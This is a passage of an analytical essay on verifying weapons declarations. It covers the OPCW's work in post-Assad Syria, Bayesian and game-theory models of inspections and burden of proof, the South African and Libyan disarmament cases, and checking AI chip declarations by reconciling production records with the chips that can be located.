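But Russia's alternative does not explain the bombs well. Only Syria made the M4000, and a group without aircraft has little use for an aerial bomb. Rebels could have captured some old casings, but Assad's government had always denied losing control of its stockpile.

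Russia also said in September that the OPCW could have closed the Syrian file much earlier if its staff had acted in good faith. This is hard to accept, because the May discoveries suggest that the staff were right to keep asking. If the OPCW had closed the file in 2020, inspectors might never have looked for the bombs. China had also called in June for the matter to end quickly, but gave the better reason that Syria needed its resources for reconstruction.

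In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council agreed to let Syria destroy some weapons on the spot, by a faster procedure, in exceptional cases. Russia's third objection is that this sets a dangerous precedent.

Destroying weapons quickly is attractive where armed groups might steal them or moving them might be unsafe. But it can also destroy evidence, as Iraq's crews did in 1991. The OPCW is therefore working out destruction plans with Syria that are meant to include verification and preserve evidence of past attacks. If inspectors record each weapon before destruction, the procedure should lose far less information than Iraq's did.

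Russia's objections were mainly to the inspectors. It still welcomed the Executive Council's decision in July to restore Syria's rights in the OPCW and praised the new government for cooperating.

### Looking for somebody else's weapons

The new government has had to piece together the details of a secret programme that it never ran. Lennie Phillips, who led an OPCW fact-finding team in Syria from 2015 to 2017, told the Council in March 2026 that the government had "no institutional knowledge" of the programme and that Assad's former officials were unlikely to supply accurate information. He said some suspected sites were rubble and others could contain mines, booby traps or leaking chemicals.

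The Convention nevertheless makes the state, not the inspectors, responsible for declaring its weapons. In November 2025 the OPCW sent its Executive Council members an assessment of what Syria would need in order to make that declaration. The gaps included protective equipment, trained specialists, and the means to store and transport chemicals safely.

Other countries can fill many of these gaps. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Qatar, Turkey and the United Kingdom joined a Syrian-led group to plan the destruction. The American delegate said that by September 2026 the OPCW's trust fund covered the expected costs of its Syrian missions for 2026 and 2027.

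The knowledge of Assad's officials is harder to replace. Syria has arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Several were major generals under Assad, a Syrian official said in Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. Prisoners were an important source for the Iraq Survey Group too, although they often shifted the blame.

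Syria is also preparing its first trial over the use of chemical weapons. Victims have waited years for this, but it may discourage witnesses from coming forward. A former officer who tells inspectors where a bomb is buried may have to explain how he knows, and he may fear prison, much as Iraq's leaders feared that admitting to old weapons would prolong sanctions. A promise of leniency for people who reveal hidden weapons might help, though survivors of the attacks could find it hard to accept.

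Israel also made the search harder by bombing known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to stop such weapons from falling "into the hands of radicals" (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The fear was understandable, because nobody knew in December 2024 who would control the depots a week later. But the strikes probably destroyed evidence along with whatever weapons they hit, and no inspector was there to record what was destroyed.

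UNSCOM faced the same problem with Iraqi munitions that coalition aircraft bombed in 1991, but it at least had an Iraqi figure for how many there had been. Syria's new government cannot provide such a figure for weapons its predecessor never declared.

Later strikes interrupted the inspections. In July 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council held a special session on the strikes, described in *OPCW Executive Council Convenes Special Session on Israeli Attacks in Syria* (2025) by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Syria told the Security Council in September 2026 that the strikes had at times stopped the work completely and forced inspectors to cancel visits.

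### The cylinders at the scrapyard

*Briefing to the Security Council* (Ebo, 2026) gives the official account of one loss under the new government. Syria had reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site in the Aleppo area, and OPCW inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026 to examine them. The inspectors found more than a dozen large containers and took eight samples from them, but the cylinders were gone. The next day Syrian officials traced the cylinders to a local scrapyard, which had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors visited the scrapyard on 29 January and saw pieces of metal that may have come from the cylinders.

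The Syrian army opened an investigation, and in May the OPCW was still ready to receive any relevant findings. On 10 December, about seven weeks before the visit, the OPCW had sent Syria a formal note reminding it to keep suspected sites intact.

A harmless explanation is that somebody sold the cylinders for scrap without knowing or caring what they were. Syria had reported them itself, which it is unlikely to have done if it meant to hide them. But inspectors cannot confirm from a few scraps of metal that all 75 were destroyed, or determine what was in them. Iraq created a similar problem when it melted down its rockets and showed inspectors the ingots.

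The evidence was lost even though the government had good intentions. To prevent another such loss, the government would need to guard more than a hundred places, some of which it may not yet have identified.

### Why did this doubt not count against Syria?

Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said in May 2026 that he did not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration". He was talking about the difficulty of tracking down everything that remained, so his doubt was about completeness as well as accuracy.

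Iraq could not have said this safely in 2002, when Colin Powell treated the gaps in its declaration as a further material breach. Syria's declaration was still incomplete in July 2026, and the OPCW's Executive Council restored the country's voting rights anyway. The decision had 67 sponsors and passed by consensus, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*.

The OPCW had to loosen its own rule to restore Syria's rights. In 2021 the member states made the return of those rights depend on a full declaration, including the sites behind the Ltamenah attacks. In November 2025 they authorised the Executive Council to restore the rights in light of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had not completed any of the steps required in 2021.

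There were good reasons to treat Syria more gently than Iraq. The most important is that when the new government can't explain something, that is weak evidence that it is hiding it. Saddam's officials had run the weapons programmes and lied about them, so it was natural to suspect another lie when they failed to explain a discrepancy. Al-Sharaa's officials had no part in Assad's programme, and they have little reason to hide what is left of it, because every bomb they find is evidence against their enemies.

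The new government might also have been unable to meet the old conditions. If nobody willing to talk knows where Assad's forces prepared the bombs for Ltamenah, Syria cannot declare the place. Keeping the penalty until it did would have punished the new government for what the old one hid.

In 2003 the American and British governments feared that Saddam would use weapons he had kept or give them to terrorists, and they took his failure to account for them as a reason to remove him. Other governments' main fear about Syria now is that somebody will find a forgotten store before the Syrian government does, which is a reason to give that government more help.

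Politics mattered too, since Syria had become an ally of the West and Russia also welcomed the decision. A government with less foreign support might have waited longer even if it had cooperated just as fully. Iraq received little credit from Washington in early 2003 for digging up bombs and naming witnesses, although the comparison is imperfect because Iraq had a long record of lying.

Restoring Syria's rights risks repeating the false reassurance of 2014. So far the OPCW has avoided this. In May it repeated that the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete", and its Executive Council said in July that it would keep monitoring Syria's work to eliminate the remaining weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. The decision to restore Syria's rights rewarded it for cooperating but did not certify that it had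 disarmed. The OPCW gave up only a little leverage, since losing its vote had never made Assad's government complete the declaration.

Syria can probably make its list much longer and more reliable, especially if the documents contain production records. It is unlikely ever to prove that the list is complete, because bombing, looting and scrap dealers have permanently removed some of the evidence. Other governments can accept this uncertainty more easily while the gaps concern Assad's conduct. They would have less reason to be patient if questions arose about the new government's own forces. The army's investigation into the 75 cylinders is an early test of how openly the government will answer such questions.

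## Why can a clean inspection fail to settle the matter, and who should bear the doubt?

UN inspectors went to more than 300 sites in Iraq before the 2003 war and found very little. Colin Powell argued that Iraq hid its weapons so well that inspections would probably find nothing, which sounds like an excuse. But a clean inspection does prove less when a state is better at hiding things. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much less.

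### What finding nothing is worth

The rule uses three numbers. The first, called the prior, is how likely you thought it was before the inspection that the state had kept weapons. The other two are how likely the evidence would be if the state had kept weapons and how likely it would be if the state had not. If those two are equal, the evidence should not change your mind. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any real country.

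*Illustration 1: inspectors find nothing.* Suppose you think there is a 70 per cent chance that a state is armed, and that inspectors would miss a real arsenal 60 per cent of the time. Now picture 100 such states. Seventy are armed, and the inspectors catch 28 of these and miss 42. The other 30 have disarmed, and the inspectors rightly find nothing there. So 72 states pass the inspection, and 42 of those 72 are armed, which is 58 per cent. With *p* for the prior and *m* for the chance of missing a real arsenal, the formula is:

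probability of weapons after a clean inspection = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If you think the state hides its weapons so well that inspectors would miss them 95 per cent of the time, a clean inspection lowers the probability that it has them only from 70 to 69 per cent.

The result also depends heavily on the prior:

| Probability of weapons before | After, if inspectors miss 60% of arsenals | After, if they miss 95% |
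|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 29% |
| 70% | 58% | 69% |
| 95% | 92% | 95% |

Two governments can therefore read the same clean report, reason correctly and still disagree sharply. One that started out thinking a violation was 30 per cent likely ends at 20 per cent, and one that started at 95 ends at 92. The inspectors can't do much about this, because the disagreement is mostly about what the state did before they arrived.

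A clean inspection can be very weak evidence of disarmament, but it cannot count against the state. In the first example, inspectors have a 28 per cent chance of finding weapons, which would raise the probability that the state has them to 100 per cent. Finding nothing must lower the probability to balance that possible rise. Powell's argument about Iraq's skill at hiding could justify lowering it only to 69 per cent, but not raising it above 70. Something else the inspectors notice, such as a hasty clean-up, might count against a state, but that is separate evidence.

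*Illustration 2: the accounts have a gap.* Suppose that 90 per cent of honest states that have lost their records would show a gap in their weapons accounts, as would 95 per cent of cheats. A gap then raises the probability of weapons only from 70 per cent to 71, so it is almost no evidence. If honest states instead usually keep good records, and only 20 per cent of them would show a gap, the same gap raises the probability to 92 per cent.

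When Blix and the Iraqi officials disagreed over whether Iraq must still have the papers, they were in effect arguing about which of these cases applied.

*Illustration 3: the state destroys everything it declared.* An honest state that wants to disarm will do this, but so will a sensible cheat that wants to look honest. If both are certain to do it, the probability that the state has kept undeclared weapons stays at 70 per cent. Destroying Syria's 1,300 tonnes was worthwhile, but it gave no reason to think that its declaration was complete.

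In real cases, nobody knows how likely inspectors are to miss an arsenal. Measuring that would require knowing how many they have missed, and most of those are presumably still secret. The formula is still useful because people who use it have to say which number they disagree about.

### How sure does a government need to be?

A government deciding whether to go to war also has to compare the harm from each possible mistake. Suppose war causes harm *C*, whether or not the weapons exist. Leaving an armed state alone causes harm *L*, and leaving a disarmed state alone causes none. If the probability of weapons is *p*, the expected harm of leaving the state alone is *p* × *L*. War looks less harmful once this exceeds *C*, which happens when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

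When *L* is large, the threshold is low, and a disarmed state may find it very hard to get below it. The table shows how many clean inspections in a row that would take, starting from a 70 per cent prior.

| Cost of leaving an armed state alone | War looks worthwhile above | Inspections needed if each misses 60% | Inspections needed if each misses 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost of war | 50% | 2 | 17 |
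| 10 times | 10% | 6 | 60 |
| 100 times | 1% | 11 | 107 |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are calculated as if each inspection had an independent chance of finding the weapons. If the weapons are somewhere nobody thinks to look, the hundredth inspection will miss them just as the first did. Some doubt then remains however long the inspectors stay, and if the stakes are high enough, that doubt alone puts an innocent state above the threshold.

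Something like this happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. In an article for a politics blog, they describe the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat unlikely but terrible events as if they were certain. The decision rule supports going to war over a 1 per cent risk only if leaving the state alone would be at least a hundred times as harmful as the war, and the doctrine leaves out that comparison.

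The rule also considers only war or doing nothing, though a government can keep sanctions in place, watch the state or wait for more evidence. In March 2003 Blix was asking for months, and the rule gives no value to what he might have learned. *L* and *C* also depend on several guesses. A state may own weapons for decades without using them, and an attack may provoke it into using them. A government may count only its own dead, or expect a much less damaging war than it gets.

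The rule treats *p* as a fixed fact about the other state. Perhaps its most serious omission is that governments decide whether to arm partly by guessing how others will treat them. A state has less reason to disarm if it expects to be attacked whatever it does, and less reason to be honest if it expects nobody to check. Political scientists and economists use game theory to study these choices together.

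### When it is safer to leave others guessing

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a powerful state facing a weak one that may be trying to build advanced weapons. It assumes that inspections are perfect and very cheap, so any problem must come from the two governments. The powerful state's leader may be a dove who never wants to attack, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who attacks only if the weak state is unarmed. The weak state's leader is usually normal, but there is a small chance that he is "crazy", the paper's term for a leader who might, for example, pass weapons to terrorists. Inspectors can count his weapons but cannot tell whether he is crazy.

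Suppose that 40 per cent of possible leaders of the powerful state are doves, 50 per cent opportunists and 10 per cent hawks. If inspections reveal everything, the weak state faces a 60 per cent chance of attack if it is unarmed and only 10 per cent if it is armed, so it has a strong reason to build weapons. If it keeps inspectors out, the powerful state cannot tell whether it is armed, so building weapons secretly does not change the chance of attack. The weapons would only help it fight back, so it has less reason to build them.

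An armed state has a reason to refuse inspectors, because revealing its weapons might make it look like the crazy type and bring on an attack. Without that risk, you might expect it to show off its weapons as a deterrent, and any refusal would reveal that a state was unarmed. In one of the model's equilibria (outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), armed and unarmed states both turn inspectors away, so the other side learns nothing from a refusal.

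Whether this helps anybody depends on the price of weapons. If they are very expensive, the weak state will not build them even under full inspection, and the usual view that inspections make the world safer is right. If they are very cheap, the weak state will probably build them anyway, and an opportunist would rather know whether it has. At prices in between, every type of powerful state can be better off not inspecting. The weak state may be better or worse off, since some opportunists will attack without knowing what it has.

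The model also lets the powerful state make a demand first. Opportunists then demand inspections, while hawks and doves both sound friendly. Hawks do so because they want their victim to stay unarmed. If the powerful state demands inspections, the weak state is certain to try to arm.

Baliga and Sjöström give Saddam as an example of a leader who used doubt as a deterrent, but the tapes of his meetings offer little support for that. Iraq also stayed under sanctions for as long as doubt remained, a penalty missing from their model. The model is still useful as a warning that inspectors who prove a state is defenceless also show its enemies that it is safe to attack. Governments that want honest answers may therefore have to offer some protection in return.

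### War by mistake

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the powerful state can learn the truth if the weak one lets inspectors in. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines what happens when the powerful state may fail to detect a weapons programme. It shows that if the powerful state could see every attempt to build weapons, there would be peace, because its threat to attack immediately would deter the other state from starting. When the work can be hidden, the other state may be tempted to build weapons in secret and present them as an accomplished fact. The powerful state knows this and may attack without proof.

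A simple version of the argument has only one round. The weaker state decides whether to build, and the stronger one decides whether to attack without seeing that choice. The stronger state's costs are the same as in the decision rule:

| | The other state is building | The other state is not building |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | *C* | *C* |
| **Hold back** | *L* | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the stronger state never attacks, the weaker one will build, which gives the stronger one a reason to attack. But if an attack is certain, building wastes money, so the weaker state won't build, and the stronger one then has no reason to attack. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the weaker state builds with probability *C*/*L*, which makes the stronger state indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

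If *L* is ten times *C*, the weaker state builds one time in ten, so nine out of ten attacks by the stronger state hit a state that was not building. Debs and Monteiro call these wars "mistaken", and in the model they can happen even when nobody is stupid or dishonest. Real governments do not choose at random, but outsiders who do not know how costly a programme would be for the other state are just as uncertain about whether it will build.

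In Debs and Monteiro's full model, which runs over many rounds, war is more likely when a state has poor information about what its rival is building. It is also more likely when the weapons would shift the balance of power a lot compared with the losses from a war to prevent them. Debs and Monteiro use this to explain why the United States attacked Iraq rather than North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could do terrible damage with ordinary weapons, so war there would have brought much heavier losses. The United States also had few options against North Korea even before it had a bomb, so a bomb would have changed less. In Iraq, the Americans expected fairly light losses from a war and feared very heavy ones from a bomb.

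William Spaniel, then a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, disagreed. He argued that inspections not only provide information but also close off the cheapest places to build weapons, which makes cheating more expensive and a promise not to cheat easier to believe. By mid-February 2003, with 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, Saddam had become much more helpful. Spaniel wrote that if the problem had been a lack of information, that was the time for the United States to negotiate, but it ignored the change.

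In a reply published with Spaniel's article, Debs and Monteiro pointed out that the United States was still not certain about Iraq's programmes. They added that even if it had known in March 2003 that there were none, it might have gone to war because it doubted that it would catch Iraq starting again. A clean inspection can therefore also fail to settle the matter because inspectors can report on what they see at the time, but a government may worry more about what happens after they leave.

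Spaniel has the stronger argument about those last weeks. Debs and Monteiro say that the main American fear was an Iraqi nuclear bomb, but the inspectors had come closer to clearing Iraq on nuclear weapons than on anything else. Fear of a future bomb can explain why this made no difference, but permanent monitoring would have been a cheaper way to address that fear than an invasion. Debs and Monteiro also accept that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. Because the theory assumes that fear, it cannot be used to distinguish a government that was really afraid from one that wanted a war for other reasons.

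### Inspectors who see too much

Debs and Monteiro argued that inspections could not prove that Iraq had stopped pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) disagree in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that one side can always watch the other closely enough if it has enough inspectors. The difficulty is that the inspectors will also see things that help their own side win a war.

In their model, a state has promised not to arm and another state watches it. Cheating costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of producing a weapon in any one period. If it fails, the other side notices the attempt with probability *τ*. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the state will keep its promise if

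[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *S* is the most the other side can offer for good behaviour, and *G* is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheat. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose because either inspectors notice the cheating or the finished weapon reveals it, and the right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

Suppose, again for illustration, that *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 1, *S* = 10 and *G* = 50. The inspectors need at least a 33 per cent chance of noticing. If the weapons are worth 80 instead of 50, they need 67 per cent. Now suppose that any inspection system with more than a 50 per cent chance of noticing would also reveal where the leader sleeps and how his guards work, and that his enemies would then rather attack than keep the deal. If the weapons are worth 50, the two sides can agree on a system with between a 33 and a 50 per cent chance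 of noticing. If they are worth 80, there is no deal that both would accept, even though both would be better off without an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a workable deal would always exist, however tempting the weapons were. The inspections could be imperfect, as long as they made cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

The history they collect fits this quite well. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because it did not want anyone to see how low its stocks had fallen. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not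 accept this itself. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile coming out was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

Coe and Vaynman think the same conflict explains why Iraq kept inspectors away from Saddam's palaces and bodyguards. They believe that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any of them, and there would have been no war.

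That is too strong, because Iraq had lied about its weapons for years before the quarrel over the palaces. In early 2003 it was letting inspectors into every site they asked to see, and the war still began. The model also deals with detecting new weapons work. Inspectors in every factory could have established that Iraq was not making anthrax, but they could not have established what it had done with the anthrax it made in 1990.

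The Iraq Survey Group searched the country thoroughly at modest cost, as Coe and Vaynman point out in reply to sceptics. But it could do so only after an invasion had put Iraq's leaders in prison. No government could agree to that kind of inspection, so it is poor evidence of what a deal could have achieved.

### Who should lose if doubt remains?

Since some doubt will nearly always remain, the parties to an agreement have to decide how to handle it. The main reason to put the burden of proof on the inspected state is that it has the information. Its officers know where the bunkers are and can answer questions in an afternoon that might take foreign inspectors a year. A state that carries the burden also has a reason to keep records and destroy its weapons in front of witnesses. If the inspectors carry it instead, the state gains from every locked door and missing file, as Assad's government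 did for a decade.

The main reason against making the state bear the doubt is that it may be unable to prove its case. If it blew up its weapons without inspectors present, it cannot repeat the explosion for them to watch. As the second illustration shows, an honest state without records looks almost exactly like a cheat, and a rule that only records can satisfy will punish both. Iraq arguably deserved a penalty for destroying the evidence, but destroying evidence is different from having the weapons.

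A burden of proof that nobody can meet also gives the inspected state little reason to try, and opponents who want the sanctions to continue can always find another gap in its evidence.

People who argue about the burden of proof often leave out how much proof is enough and what happens if the state cannot supply it. Lavrov asked for complete proof of any Syrian violation, and Debs and Monteiro write that the United States wanted "incontrovertible evidence" that Iraq had disarmed. Inspections could hardly have met either standard, so whoever carried the burden was almost certain to lose.

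The decision rule suggests that the burden of proof should depend on the penalty. Keeping a few dozen inspectors in a country does very little harm compared with missing an arsenal, so even a small probability of weapons justifies it. It is fair to make the state prove its case before the inspectors go home. War does far more harm, and it kills people who had nothing to do with the weapons. Those who want a war should have to produce evidence that the weapons exist, not just that the state's accounts do not add up.

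There is also a middle course, similar to the distinction courts make between having to produce evidence and having to convince the judge. The state must give inspectors access, documents and witnesses, and must try to explain each gap, but it does not have to provide certainty. If it has done everything it reasonably can, the remaining doubt leads to more monitoring, not punishment. If it withholds something it has, the inspectors can count that against it.

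This works better than demanding proof because honest states can do it and cheats find it risky. Suppose that 80 per cent of honest states would let inspectors question their weapons scientists alone, but only 20 per cent of cheats would. If a state agrees, the probability that it has weapons falls from 70 per cent to 37 per cent, a much bigger change than the clean inspection produced. If it refuses, the probability rises to 90 per cent.

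But an honest government may refuse because it fears spies or an attack. If half of honest states would refuse for that reason, a refusal raises the probability only to 79 per cent. Inspectors should therefore find out why a state is refusing and, if they can, offer a safer way to answer the same question. A neutral inspection body or a limited instrument like the missile sensor can make a refusal harder to excuse.

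Somebody still has to judge whether the state is really cooperating. The Security Council's 1999 offer to Iraq was something like the middle course, but it never made clear what would count as cooperation. A state can also cooperate everywhere except at the one site where it is hiding weapons. South Africa and Libya both cooperated with inspectors, with very different results.

### South Africa: secret destruction that others came to believe

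South Africa did several of the things that later made Iraq look guilty. It had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh when its president ordered their destruction in February 1990. Its technicians secretly took them apart and melted down the highly enriched uranium. They finished in September 1991, ten days before the country's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect. South Africa then declared its nuclear material without mentioning that it had ever built bombs. It later pointed out, in a statement circulated by the United Nations, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require it to disclose them.

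According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), inspectors found no evidence that South Africa's lists of facilities and nuclear material were incomplete. Following a tip, they had also visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, and taken samples around a metal building that officials said was a store and workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear testing there. But Vastrap had two shafts that South Africa had dug in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests and then abandoned. The report was accurate about what the inspectors had seen, but readers could not tell from it that the site had been prepared for nuclear tests.

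President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. In the week before, officials had destroyed most of the programme's secret papers on his orders. If Iraq had done that, few governments would have believed anything else it said. Waldo Stumpf, who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had not confessed earlier because it feared the kind of confrontational inspections that Iraq was getting.

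Yet inspectors could check most of the story. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), thousands of operating records from the plant that had made the bomb uranium still existed, some from the 1970s. Inspectors used them to estimate how much the plant could have produced. Their first calculation had not balanced, but the records and talks with the plant's staff explained most of the difference. They also found that the weapons builders' records of removing the uranium from the bombs matched the Atomic Energy Corporation's own accounts.

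South Africa let the inspectors go wherever they asked, including places it had not listed. In July 1993 they watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and concrete. By September they had carried out more than 150 inspections and had a standing invitation to return to any site connected with the programme.

The evidence was still incomplete. Nobody had kept records of the ordinary uranium used in the experimental devices, or of how the first bomb was dismantled. The accounts of a second enrichment plant did not balance, though the inspectors gave this lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. The IAEA worded its conclusions cautiously to reflect these gaps. It was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of bomb uranium was consistent with what the first plant could have made, and there was "no indication" that sensitive weapon parts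 remained in usable form. By 1995 the IAEA was satisfied that all the nuclear material was accounted for, according to South African History Online's *SA signs Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*.

So South Africa produced enough evidence to make a hidden bomb unlikely, but not the kind of proof that Powell wanted from Iraq. Three things made this easier than clearing Iraq of chemical and biological weapons. The inspectors were accounting for uranium, so they had a good chance of noticing if a lot was missing. South Africa had also chosen to disarm, so it was less likely to be hiding something, and no powerful government was looking for a reason to overthrow de Klerk.

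If the first illustration instead used a prior of 30 per cent and inspectors who missed only 20 per cent of arsenals, the chance of weapons after a clean inspection would be 8 per cent. These figures are also invented, but they show how two modest advantages can add up. South Africa had also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, and no international inspectors verified that those had ended. Its success therefore does not show that openness alone would have cleared Iraq of the suspicion that it had anthrax.

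Some of the best proof that a weapon is gone is also a guide to making another, so the usual advice to keep every record does not always hold. Inspectors told South Africa to keep its archive for three more months in case they had questions, and then to destroy the remaining drawings and parts that could help somebody build a bomb. A state can reasonably destroy such papers, but it should let inspectors read them first.

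### Libya: cooperation that left something out

Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya left some chemical munitions undeclared during what looked like another successful disarmament. In December 2003 it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and early the next year Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government invited inspectors in, declared a stock of mustard agent and began destroying chemical munitions under their supervision. The new authorities reported the undeclared munitions after rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011.

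Gaddafi's government had done most of what the middle course requires and had still hidden some artillery shells. Cooperation is good evidence when it would be difficult for a cheat, but opening a nuclear programme to foreigners does not make shells harder to hide. Inspectors should therefore judge cooperation separately for each kind of weapon and give little credit for access to places where nobody would have hidden anything.

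In both Libya and Syria, the hidden weapons came to light only after the government that hid them had fallen. Most governments that have declared chemical weapons have not fallen since, and nobody has searched their countries with the help of their enemies. Some of their declarations may therefore be incomplete. Two cases don't show that most are, but the lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that the other governments declared everything.

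The middle course at least limits the damage from a mistake like this. If a state's cooperation earns it relief from penalties but inspectors keep their right to return, a later discovery of undeclared weapons leads to a corrected declaration and the destruction of those weapons. Libya's new government declared the weapons it had found, and inspectors could check them under the treaty that Gaddafi had joined.

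## Against what could a declaration about AI be checked for completeness?

Suppose several governments agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems, and each had to declare its advanced chips, data centres and large training runs (the long computations that produce AI models). Inspectors could check the accuracy of these lists by visiting the data centres and counting the chips. But as in Iraq and Syria, it would be harder to check that the lists were complete.

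*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out a detailed plan in which organisations with large numbers of AI chips would declare what they own and what they use it for. A state could leave something out by running unlisted work in a listed data centre or by having chips that it never listed. Either gap could hide a violation, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. No such agreement exists, so nobody has tried the proposed checks on a state determined to cheat.

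The main proposed checks do different jobs:

| Check | Is the list accurate? | Is the list complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Confirm that an owner received the chips it lists | Give a total that the lists should add up to |
| Satellite images and power data | Confirm the place and rough size of a data centre | Can reveal large unlisted data centres |
| On-site inspection | Confirms the number and type of chips | Helps only where inspectors know to look |
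| Repeating parts of a training run | Confirms that the run happened as described | No help |
| Meters and other devices attached to chips | Confirm how hard the chips worked | Can reveal unlisted work in listed data centres |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Can expose a false entry | Can reveal whatever somebody knows |

### Counting chips from the factory

A state can prove that it has an AI system by using it, but it will struggle to prove that it has none. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead tracking something that AI needs and that exists in limited quantity, such as chips. If inspectors know how many chips there are and can account for most of them, only the rest can be doing undeclared work.

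Very few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could therefore compare one company's records with another's. UNSCOM tried something similar when it estimated Iraq's anthrax from its growth media. The comparison would be much more exact for chips, because each chip model has a fixed amount of memory.

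The count would miss any chips made in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could hide a factory able to make leading AI chips today, though this could change if less advanced chips became good enough.

Inspectors could trace chips one by one, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's imported Scuds. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory until someone destroys them. If 2 per cent of an owner's chips had gone elsewhere, a random check of only 200 would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

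This works for chips that inspectors have followed since they left the factory, but companies have already sold millions without such tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors could reliably track new chips, they would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. The opening declaration would then matter most, as it did in Iraq and Syria.

### A chip balance

For the chips already sold, inspectors would have to do what UNSCOM did with mustard gas and subtract what they could find from what the factories had made. The figures here are invented:

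| AI chips | Number | Assumed error | Error in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| Located | −960,000 | 1% | 9,600 |
| Retired | −20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **20,000** | | **about 22,500** |

If the errors are independent, the standard error is about 22,500 chips, slightly more than the 20,000 unaccounted for. Somebody might be hiding a cluster of that size, or the missing chips might never have existed.

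The balance still gives inspectors an upper limit. Adding twice the standard error to the remainder gives 65,000, so they could be fairly confident that nobody had hidden 100,000.

They could also reduce the errors, which was hardly possible for gas that Iraq had fired in the 1980s. If factory logs and serial numbers cut the errors in the numbers of chips made and located to 0.1 per cent, the standard error would fall to about 4,200, and 20,000 missing chips would be hard to dismiss as a mistake. Most of the remaining error would come from retired chips. Inspectors should therefore count broken chips before anyone destroys them, or they may have only pieces of metal to examine, as the OPCW did near Aleppo.

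### How many chips are missing now?

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to a particular data centre, although it had looked only for large data centres.

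These figures are estimates. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, does not consistently publish its sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI works them out from revenue and prices. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. It had failed to subtract one company's chips from a category called "Other". (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.) The error was about as large as the whole gap that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

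The evidence is better on chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total by the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the percentages in the chip balance applied to 20.2 million chips, about 400,000 would be missing, with a standard error of about 455,000. With an error that large, the balance might not reveal even smuggling on the scale that Epoch estimates.

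Epoch's range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. If that were 80 per cent of the true total, the total would be around 350,000, but if it were 10 per cent, nearly 3 million. Neither figure allows for false allegations. Epoch therefore made a second estimate, of about 700,000, from the number of sellers in China and how much each might sell. The two methods roughly agree, but they share some of the same cases.

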